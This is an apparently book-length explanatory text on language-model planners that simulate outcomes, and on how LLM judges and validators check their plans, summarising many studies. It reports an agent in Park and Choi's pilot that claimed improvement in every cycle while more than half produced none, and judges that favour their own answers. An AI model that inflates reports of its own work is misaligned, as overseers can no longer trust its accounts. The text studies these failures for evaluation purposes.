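Language models can make the same error. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) found it in GPT-3, using Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, in which the reader judges whether a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Because the problem is so famous, a model may simply repeat answers from its training data, so Bowen Jiang and colleagues (2024) wrote new versions. They found that models' answers depended on superficial details such as the name Linda. All of these models are old now, and a current one may well do better.

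A developer can test the model in use by asking it for the probability of an event and of a more detailed version of that event, then counting how often it wrongly rates the detailed version as more likely. The two questions go in separate conversations so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit the other. Daniel Paleka and colleagues built a set of such consistency checks for language-model forecasters in 2024 and found that the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. But a consistent model can still be badly wrong. A model that gives a pedestrian stepping out a 20% chance, and a pedestrian stepping out in the rain a 10% chance, passes the check even if the true probabilities are a hundred times lower.

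## Language models that plan by predicting outcomes

Some planners use a language model to propose actions, describe in text what each would lead to, and score its own descriptions. This appeals to developers because a language model already contains a lot of knowledge about how websites, kitchens and board games work, so they don't have to train a world model first. Testers can also read the predictions, which they can't do with a latent state, but a fluent description can still be wrong.

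### One model in every role

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced a design called Reasoning via Planning in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which an agent moves up to five blocks into a required arrangement. The state is a written description of where the blocks are, and an action is an instruction to move one. Given a state and an action, the language model writes what changes.

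The score for a step can combine several numbers:

- the probability that the model assigns to the action when it acts as the agent
- the share of repeated predictions that agree with each other
- the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct
- a formula for the task, such as the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets

All but the last come from the model's own outputs, and a mistake the model makes every time still gets a perfect agreement score. The formula is independent of the model, but it takes the predicted state as input.

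The planner then runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. Starting from the current state, it repeatedly follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the current estimate of future reward, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the action there, and $w$ sets how much to favour rarely tried actions. With $w$ = 1 and 20 visits to the state, an action tried 16 times gets a bonus of 0.43, and one tried four times gets 0.87. At the end of the branch, the model proposes new actions and simulates their results until the episode ends. The search then uses the rewards to update $Q$ along the whole path.

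With 20 rounds of search, the model LLaMA-33B solved every Blocksworld puzzle that needed two moves, 88% of those that needed four and 42% of those that needed six. Without search, it solved 17%, 2% and none. But Blocksworld suits this method well, because moves have fixed results, a program listed the legal ones, and a formula could be used to check for the goal. On school mathematics problems, where the scores came from the model's own judgments, the search got 48.6% right, compared with 46.8% for sampling ten answers without search and taking the most common one. Combining the answers from several search rounds raised the search's score to 51.6%.

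### Trying out clicks before making them

A web agent often can't undo a mistake, such as submitting an order. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer to compare clicks before making any of them:

1. GPT-4o suggests several actions for the current page and then removes the irrelevant ones.
2. A world model, either GPT-4o or a smaller trained model, writes a short description of what each action would change.
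3. GPT-4o rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0).
4. The planner averages the ratings over several imagined results for each action.
5. It executes the action with the best average, looks at the real page and starts again.

In one example, the options were to click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. "Electronics" scored highest, at 0.8, the score that three ratings of "complete" and two of "on track" would give.

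WebDreamer completed 23.6% of tasks on copies of three websites, compared with 17.6% for an agent that didn't plan. On two sets of tasks on live sites, the success rate rose from 26.0% to 37.0% and from 20.2% to 25.0%. Any one of these gains could be luck, but that is less likely for the combined result of 118 successes in 437 tasks instead of 88. A rival method that tried actions on the actual pages and backtracked reached 26.2% on the copied sites, but it took 786 seconds per shopping task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the agent that didn't plan.

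Gu and colleagues found that simulating a single step worked best. The quality of the world model also mattered. With a small model making the predictions, the success rate on the copied sites was 17.2%, slightly worse than with no planning. Training that model on 3.1 million web interactions raised the rate to 21.9%. However, another language model wrote the training descriptions from screenshots taken before and after each action, so the small model may have learned the other model's mistakes.

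### Passing values back from imagined futures

To look several steps ahead, a planner has to turn the value of distant states into a score for the next action. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, do this with a recursion:

$$Q(o,a) = r' - \lambda + \gamma \hat V(o')$$

The language model predicts the immediate reward $r'$ and the next observation $o'$. The constant λ is a small penalty per step, and γ is the discount factor. If $o'$ is at the depth limit or ends the episode, the language model also estimates its value $\hat V(o')$. Otherwise the planner applies the same formula to the actions available at $o'$ and uses the highest result.

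Here is an invented example on a grid with holes, looking two moves ahead with λ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and no immediate rewards:

| First move | Second move | Estimated value of the end state | Q of the second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 7.1 |
| Right | Down | 5 | 4.4 |
| Down | Right | 10 | 8.9 |
| Down | Down | 2 | 1.7 |

The best continuation after moving right is worth 7.1, so moving right scores −0.1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.3. Moving down scores −0.1 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 7.9, so the agent moves down. If the square with the estimated value of 10 is really a hole worth nothing, moving down would have scored only 1.4 with a correct estimate. The optimizer's curse applies at every level of the search because the planner takes a maximum at each one.

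Holt and colleagues use settings such as four actions per state and a depth of three, which can require 84 simulated steps and 64 value estimates for one decision. To improve the predictions, their agent writes short facts after each episode, such as the position of a hole, and includes them in later prompts. It keeps a fact only if including it would have reduced the prediction errors on the episode just finished. Holt and colleagues describe this check as a heuristic internal to the model. The agent also discards any fact that the next episode contradicts.

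The facts accounted for much of the benefit. On a small resource-collecting game, the full planner had a total return of 150.3, and an agent that used the facts without searching had 149.7. On the grid with holes, the planner had 31.8 and the agent without search had 20.2, with overlapping confidence intervals. Search helped more on three household tasks, raising the return on one from 4.7 to 21.3. Without the facts, looking ahead could make the agent worse.

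### Measuring predictions written in text

Predictions written as text are easy to read but awkward to score. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), even the predicted reward is a sentence, so a program can't subtract it from the actual reward. An exact-match test rejects a correct prediction that uses different words, while a measure of shared words may give a high score to a predicted shopping page with the wrong price.

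In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore also measured whether plans made inside a text world model work outside it. They had an agent act in the world model, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. The table gives exact-match accuracy for two world models and the average consistency ratio for seven agents acting in the fine-tuned one.

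| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

If every wrong prediction ruined a plan and errors were independent, 79.1% accuracy would leave about 10% of ten-step plans intact. The ratio of 0.67 suggests that many errors on WebShop don't affect what the agent does.

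The averages hide errors in both directions. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every game inside the world model but in only 69% when Li and colleagues replayed its actions in the real environment. On WebShop, GPT-5 succeeded 51% of the time in the real environment but only 33% of the time inside the model. The ratio also compares totals, so it could equal 1 even if the replayed actions solved entirely different tasks. For ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't observe, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

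As with grasping a cube, success can depend on a few moments that an average hides. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that performance across 31 environments depended mostly on a few key steps and only weakly on task length. They argue for testing a world model directly on decisions, by having it verify a policy, propose actions and plan. Combining these functions tended to make the results less stable, which partly hid the difference between a stronger and a weaker model. Testers should therefore test each function separately before the whole planner.

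### Predicting what other people will do

In the environments above, nothing much happens unless the agent acts. A trader or a negotiator also has to predict what other people will do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, separated this problem from that of predicting what follows once everyone has acted. In symbols, with $A$ for the agent's actions and $B$ for everyone else's,

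$$P(\text{outcome} \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(B \mid A)\, P(\text{outcome} \mid A, B)$$

where every term also depends on the history so far. In a board game with fixed rules, the second factor on the right requires only the rules, but the first requires predicting the players.

Ni and colleagues studied Diplomacy, a game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. The players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. They replayed 33,279 human games through a rules engine and kept the 99.7% that it reproduced exactly. They also used 79 million trading orders from 4,176 markets on Polymarket, where people bet on future events.

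Each model predicted the next Diplomacy board twice, once given every player's orders and once given only the agent's. The table shows the share of predicted boards that were right in every detail.

| Method | All orders given | Only the agent's orders given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 20.8% |
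| Assume that every given order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |

Most of the successes came from the simpler phases, in which players withdraw beaten units or add new ones. In the phases where units move and fight, Qwen3-8B predicted 30.8% of boards correctly when given all the orders and 1.8% when given only the agent's. Applying the agent's own orders and leaving every other unit in place produced the correct board 1.9% of the time.

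More training data mostly helped the model learn the rules. When Ni and colleagues increased the training set for Qwen3-1.7B from 5,000 to 320,000 examples, its accuracy rose from 48.9% to 88.4% with all orders given, and from 16.2% to 25.4% with only the agent's orders. In the movement phases, accuracy with only the agent's orders stayed below 2%. In a separate set of games that allowed negotiation, giving the model the agent's messages hardly helped.

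Predicting the whole board exactly is a harsh test, because even an excellent forecaster can't know which of several sensible orders a rival will choose. If a forecaster predicted each of 20 orders correctly 80% of the time, independently, it would get all 20 right only about 1% of the time. Scoring each unit separately is more lenient but can be misleading, because simply copying the old board scored 81.5%. Qwen3-8B, given only the agent's orders, scored 84.3%.

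On Polymarket, the models predicted whether a price would fall, rise or stay the same over an hour. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when given everyone's orders and 60.2% when given only the agent's. The gap depended on who was moving the price. For Qwen3-1.7B, including the other traders' orders added about 22 percentage points to its accuracy when the agent did nothing, but only about one when the agent had just placed a large order.

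### Imagined rivals and false effects

The gap between predicting with all orders and with only the agent's orders widens over a rollout. With all orders given, Qwen3-8B scored 97.9% per unit at the fifth step when it started each step from the true board, and 94.1% when it started from its own previous predictions. With only the agent's orders, the two scores were 86.5% and 55.4%, and none of the 500 rollouts ended with an exactly correct board. On Polymarket, no model's 24-hour forecast had a smaller average price error than assuming the price would stay the same.

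The researchers also replaced the agent's orders with orders that nobody had given and used the engine to find the true result. In some cases, the new orders led to the same next board as the original ones. Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of those cases with only the agent's orders, and in 29.4% with everyone's orders.

These false effects arise partly because the model has to fill in the missing orders. If it has France attack in one prediction and hold in the other, the two boards differ even though the agent's change had no effect. A planner could reduce this problem by generating several sets of rival orders and testing every candidate against the same sets.

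The prompted models did worse when they had more information. GPT-6-Sol predicted a false difference in 40.4% of cases when given only the agent's orders and in 83.3% when given everyone's. Some of these false differences came from random variation. When Ni and colleagues repeated 17 groups of identical requests, GPT-6-Sol gave consistent answers in only three groups, while the fine-tuned models did so in all 17. A tester should therefore measure how much a model's answers vary for one action before comparing two actions.

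### More candidates, no more gain

Ni and colleagues tested whether these errors matter for decisions by using DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, for the agent and its six opponents. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres (the cities that players compete for) after ten phases as it had at the start.

When Qwen3-1.7B simulated the game from the agent's orders alone, the agent succeeded in 82.8% of 500 games. The same orders succeeded in 41.2% when replayed in the game engine. An agent that played in the engine from the start succeeded in 65.0%.

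Part of the drop comes from the replay, because a fixed list of orders can't adapt to the real board. But even the agent that could adapt did much worse than the world model predicted. Nobody had searched for plans that fooled the model, so exploitation doesn't explain the difference. The definition of success may contribute, since a model that wrongly leaves the board unchanged will always predict success. When the world model was given everyone's orders, the predicted and replayed success rates were much closer, at 55.8% and 50.8%.

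In another experiment, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders in each movement phase. The world model predicted the board after each set, and a formula counted the agent's supply centres and surviving units. With a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples as the world model, choosing among ten candidates gained the agent nearly as many centres as choosing with the rules engine, provided the model received the opponents' actual orders. The agent gained almost nothing when the model received only the agent's own orders.

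The researchers then raised the number of candidates, up to 32. When they gave the model only the agent's orders, the predicted gain of the chosen candidate kept rising, but its actual gain in the engine did not. The planner increasingly chose orders that looked good because of wrong guesses about the opponents. A developer who tracked only the predicted gain would wrongly conclude that more search was helping.

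Imagined games were more useful as training material. Ni and colleagues trained policies to copy the agent's orders from successful games, then tested each policy from 200 starting positions:

| Training games | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |
| 1,000 real, starting from the world model trained on 320,000 examples | 59.5% |

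Differences of a few points here could be chance. The imagined games also depended on real data, because the world model that produced them had learned from 320,000 examples from real games. The imagined games probably help because the orders still come from DipNet, and a sensible order on a plausible but wrong board can still be worth copying. A plan, however, depends on the predicted board being right.

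All of the planning results come from one board game, because Polymarket has no engine that can show what would have happened if the agent had placed a different order. The opponents in the game followed a fixed policy. People who adapt to the agent could be harder to predict, but the study doesn't test this.

### Agents that ignore or misuse a good simulator

Accurate predictions help only if the agent uses them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of simulating an action before taking it. In four interactive tasks, including navigating a grid with holes and moving objects with a robot arm, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so any harm from using it had to come from the agent.

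GPT-5 used the simulator in about 21% of the interactive cases, and its average success rate barely changed (47% without the simulator and 48% with it). Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every case, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. For questions about images, the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and several other models used it in fewer than 1% of cases.

Qian and colleagues also report that agents misused about 15% of predicted rollouts. In their summary, they put the loss in performance at up to 5%, although Llama 4 Maverick's loss was larger. Forcing the models to simulate before acting worsened the average result on every interactive task.

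Some agents simulated the same actions repeatedly without making progress. On the image questions, agents often used the simulator to try to confirm a guess, and the simulator could produce a plausible picture of the wrong answer. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several rival hypotheses and comparing each with what the agent observes. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, but difficult tasks could cause both.

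GPT-4o labeled the causes of success and failure, so the breakdown depends on how accurate those labels are. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use simulators better. The method is still useful for testing any agent. A developer can replace the world model with an exact simulator, and if the agent still chooses badly, better predictions alone won't fix the problem.

### Keeping false statements out of memory

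Language agents usually keep a running record of what has happened. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, simulated outcomes went into the same record as real ones. If an agent predicts that opening a drawer will reveal a key and later treats the key as found, every plan that follows may depend on a key that doesn't exist.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, propose HYBRID-WM to limit this. It pairs the language model with a small model trained specifically to predict transitions. The small model outlines the plan to guide the agent's actions, and the system keeps the agent's imagined transitions consistent with the small model's predictions. On four planning benchmarks, HYBRID-WM improved success and reduced the spread of false state information, with modest extra computation.

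A small transition model suits these benchmarks because they are structured as graphs, with states joined by permitted moves. In Diplomacy, the orders hidden from the first model would also be hidden from a second. The small model can also be wrong, and keeping the agent consistent with it would then preserve the error.

A simpler precaution is to label every statement in the record as observed or predicted, and to replace predictions when observations become available. The agent can delete the imagined key as soon as it opens the drawer. If it never opens the drawer, the prediction stays in the record, but the label shows that nobody has checked it.

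## When the model judges its own plans

Labelling a prediction as unchecked helps only if it is checked before the agent acts on it. In many planners, the language model that made the prediction also checks it.

Suppose an agent has to free space on a company's server, and the model wrongly predicts that the server will keep deleted files for 30 days. It proposes deleting an old customer archive and predicts that the disk will have enough space and that staff will still be able to restore the archive. It then rates this outcome highly, which is correct because the outcome it described is good. But the description contains no evidence that the outcome would occur, and even a very capable judge can't supply that evidence if it sees only the description.

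A judge that is also given the plan can use what it has learned about servers. A different model might reject the plan because it has learned that this server erases files immediately. The model that made the prediction will probably approve the plan, because it makes the same mistake about the server when it judges as when it simulates.

### How bad plans get approved

Suppose a planner produces 30 bad plans. Twenty rest on a false belief that the simulator and the judge share, and the judge misses 90% of these. The other ten have ordinary faults, of which it misses 20%. The number of bad plans that pass is

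$$20 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.2 = 20$$

A judge that missed 20% of both kinds would pass only six.

A mix like this is plausible because the planner has already dropped the plans the model predicted would fail, so most of the bad plans that remain are ones the model is wrong about. The same selection made predicted cost useless for detecting adversarial plans. In Diplomacy, it raised the predicted gain but not the real gain.

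Some evaluators of simulated robots take the majority of five verdicts, but this reduces only random errors. If the verdicts on a plan are independent, the majority misses 6% of the ordinary faults but 99% of the plans that rest on the shared belief, so about 20 of the 30 bad plans still pass.

### Adding other models as judges

A panel of different models should do better if the models make different mistakes. Suppose the error in each judge's score has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. When $m$ judges average their scores, the variance of the error is

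$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

With $r$ = 0.6, five judges reduce the variance to 0.68 $s^2$, and 15 judges reduce it to 0.63 $s^2$. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.6 $s^2$, whereas two judges with independent errors would reduce it to 0.5 $s^2$.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. (These are rates of agreement, so they don't give a value for $r$.)

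Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting, but a panel fails whatever the cause. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when from different companies, which is a problem for a developer who wants a panel of the best models. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

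Voting can be much less accurate when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be wrong on fewer than 1% of questions. Even a unanimous vote can be wrong, as in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), where all 37 models chose the same wrong answer to a question with ten options.

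### Does a judge favour its own work?

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models can recognise their own writing, and that models that were better at recognising it also favoured it more when judging.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-examined this experiment and three others. They suspected that a judge might pick its own wrong answer because it can't answer the question correctly, not because it wrote the answer. So they took questions the judge had answered badly and measured how often it picked its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured again.

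Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference also appeared with the other model's answers. On one set of news summaries from the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to favour its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. Some self-preference remained after the control. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

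I don't find this reassuring for planners. If a judge does badly on questions it can't answer itself, no matter who wrote the answer, it will also do badly on plans that rest on its own mistaken beliefs. Having another model write the plans won't help if that model shares those beliefs.

These experiments used older models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

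On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Both rankings are of the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes good answers. For example, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked it first, so the difference was only 0.97 places.

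Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of 200 questions. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard, presumably because models respond to a familiar style or to an answer that reflects their own view of what matters. A model may also sometimes be right about its answer when the other seven are wrong. The doctors' review that could settle this is incomplete.

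*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of leading models favouring responses from their own model family. Its judges decide whether a response is acceptable, which may depend less on taste than ranking eight full answers does.

### Asking a model to correct itself

A judge can also send a plan back for revision. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%, because the model could no longer replace a right answer with a wrong one.

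Debate between copies of a model didn't solve the problem. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

These models are very old now, but greater ability doesn't automatically fix poor self-correction. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Li in which stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models did. The stronger models' errors were deeper, so fewer were easy to catch.

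Whether a model corrects its own error also depends on the kind of error. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that ordinary language models mostly corrected themselves after an error became visible, for example as a contradiction or a failed check. Models trained to reason at length also went back and questioned steps that showed no obvious fault. Such questioning might help the server agent notice that it had never confirmed the 30-day rule. But the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that internal feedback can't supply information the model lacks, so the agent still has to look at the server's settings.

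### Six improvements that made a website worse

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when a judge can't see the result that matters. In each run, an agent made six changes to a website to try to increase sign-ups. A simulator of website visitors calculated the sign-ups from features such as the page's size and the number of steps in the form. The agent had no access to the simulator.

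Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. In the first, the agent's own claim was enough. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the agent's explanation, the full text of the files and the exact edits. It was told to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. In the third, the system kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. The table gives averages over three runs, all starting from 33.3 sign-ups.

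| What decided | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of the experiment, but 56% of the cycles produced none. In one run where the agent judged its own changes, the first three raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and the next three lowered them to 91. The later changes included customer testimonials and other standard marketing techniques.

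The stronger judge accepted four of the ten changes that brought no gain and rejected three of the eight real improvements. For example, it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy. The judge's input showed that the page was larger, but not how much the simulated visitors minded.

Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with five visible requirements, such as a form with an email field and text of 40 to 80 words. The same judge made no errors, because the files contained everything it needed. The agent's own claims still led it to accept useless changes half the time.

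This is a small pilot with one agent model, and its simulated visitors follow an invented formula. A judge that is right about real websites could score badly if the formula is unrealistic. Park and Choi also revised their definition of a wrongly accepted change. The registered definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and under it all three methods would have scored zero. Both tasks used the same judge, so the contrast between them is still good evidence that the judge's access to the result matters.

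### When checking is easier than planning

A model can review its own work well if it has the relevant evidence and checking a plan takes less skill than producing one. A sudoku player, for example, can check a finished grid much faster than they can fill one in.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on Blocksworld, the block-moving puzzle from the previous section. The prompt contained the complete rules. For each action in a plan, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to look up the conditions the action requires, check whether they held, and write down the resulting state. If it found a fault, it wrote a new plan with the failed plan and the critique in its context.

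| Task | No review | Self-review | Review by an exact validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Harder logistics | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

The first self-review figure comes from a majority vote over five verdicts. A single verdict gave 85.5%, so voting helped, which suggests that many of the reviewer's errors were random.

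The gains depended on checking every step. In a separate comparison on the puzzles with up to seven blocks, accuracy rose from about 56% to 79.5% with the full instructions. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the rules and told the model only to verify the plan by reasoning about it, accuracy was 57.5%. Most of the remaining errors were flawed plans that the model approved, and it rarely rejected correct ones.

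Earlier results on the same puzzle were much worse. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a system that used a language model as its critic solved 55 of 100 problems, compared with 88 when an exact validator checked the plans. Better models and prompts have clearly narrowed that gap, but on puzzles where the rules are complete and the starting state is known. The server agent could check every step of its plan just as carefully and still approve it, because the 30-day rule would be one of the facts it checked against.

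### Validators outside the model

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a design that pairs a language model with external validators. The model generates a plan, and the validators check it and report any faults to the model, which then tries again. A plan goes ahead only after the validators accept it, so its correctness depends on them and not on the model's assessment of its own work.

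The validator can be a proof checker, a rules engine or a test suite that runs the proposed code. It doesn't need to give the model detailed criticism. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reported good results from having a model make many guesses and an exact verifier pick out a correct one.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) shows how much a validator could catch. The researchers gave four language models 50 tasks, such as assigning hospital patients to suitable beds, and checked every action against formal rules that the models couldn't see. Of the 40 tasks that had a solution, the best method solved 77.5% when the model wrote out a whole plan in advance. The best result was 40.0% when agents acted one step at a time and any impossible action ended the attempt.

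Adding a critic from the same model barely changed the share of attempts that ended because the agent tried something impossible, which was 66% with the critic and 67% without it. The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't look at the current state. It also used steps from the agent's allowance, so 15.0% of attempts ran out, compared with 0.6% without it. The agents could have looked at the state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions.

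Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore recommend that a validator block impossible actions before execution, instead of leaving the model to decide when to check. They didn't test this, and they leave open whether agents would recover after a blocked action. Blocking also wouldn't help agents notice that a task has no solution, which they did in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks. Each model ran only once per task and method. The models were also older and had no special training in reasoning, so current models may do better.

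A validator needs access to the real state. If it checks the server agent's plan against the simulator's predicted state, it will find the archive safely in the bin and approve the plan. A single query to the server about how long deleted files remain would let the validator reject every plan that assumes they remain for 30 days.

A validator also checks only what its rules cover, so it can permit an action that is a bad idea. In Park and Choi's experiment, removing the step that verified email addresses raised the sign-up count, so the external evaluator accepted it. The language-model judge reasonably flagged the change as merely inflating the number of unverified sign-ups. I think this is a good argument for keeping a model as judge alongside the validator, able to reject a plan but not to overrule the validator's rejection.

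### How to test a judge

A tester can start by mixing plans that are known to fail with plans that work. The easiest way to make a failing plan is to damage a good one, for instance by removing a step that a later step needs. Models can be quite good at noticing such damage. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special training in reasoning could often recover from errors that researchers inserted into their reasoning.

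But the model may catch inserted errors more easily than its own, which fit its predictions. The test set should also include plans that the model proposed and predicted would succeed, but that failed when executed. In the example of 30 bad plans, a tester who inserted only ordinary faults would measure a miss rate of 20% and expect six bad plans to pass, but 20 would actually pass.

The judge shouldn't know which model wrote a plan. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels naming the judge or another model as the author can bias verdicts in either direction. Style can also reveal the author, so rewriting all plans in one plain format helps. The tester can then use Roytburg and colleagues' control, which is to include failing plans by other models for the same tasks. If the judge approves its own failing plans more often than the others,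 it favours its own work. If it approves both equally often, it probably can't tell that they fail, and changing the author won't help.

The correct verdicts should come from executing the plans in a trusted environment. Another model's verdicts are a poor substitute because both models may make the same error. For each failed plan, the tester can show the judge a record of what happened in place of the simulated outcome. If the judge rejects the real outcome but approves the simulated one, its standards are sound and the error is in the prediction.

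Finally, the tester should report misses (failing plans that the judge approves) separately from false alarms (working plans that it rejects). Suppose 90 of 100 plans work and ten fail:

| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| Checks carefully | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 87% |

The first judge has the higher accuracy but prevents no failures. The second prevents six failures but rejects nine plans unnecessarily, which is worthwhile if a rejection means another minute of planning and a failure means losing the customer archive. However, ten failures are too few to measure the miss rate well. By the rule of three, even a judge that catches 30 out of 30 planted failures could still miss up to about 10% of failures of that kind.

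## Limiting how far the planner relies on its forecasts

A judge can reject a plan only after the search has chosen it, but a developer can also make the search itself give less weight to doubtful forecasts. Most of the methods for doing this date from 2018 to 2020, and later work has found cases where several of them fail.

### Asking five models instead of one

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner with five world models. Each model is trained on its own random sample of the same recordings, drawn with replacement, so each sample repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of them. The models end up alike where recordings are plentiful and differ where they are sparse, so disagreement between them is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Each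 model also predicts a bell curve instead of a single outcome, and the curve's width represents aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even with unlimited data.

To score a plan, PETS simulates it many times with different models and averages the predicted rewards. Suppose the five models value two plans like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
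|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Plan B | 18 | 15 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 13 | 4.9 |

Averaging favours plan B. It gives some protection against model exploitation, since a plan that exploits an error in only one model gets a fifth of the benefit. But disagreement between the models doesn't in itself lower a plan's score. A more cautious planner subtracts a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation from the mean. With $k$ = 1, plan A scores about 9.4 and plan B about 8.1, so the planner picks A. With any $k$ below about 0.7, it picks B.

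Four of the five models rate B above A. B is a reasonable risk if a value of 4 means a slow delivery, but A is probably better if it means a broken robot.

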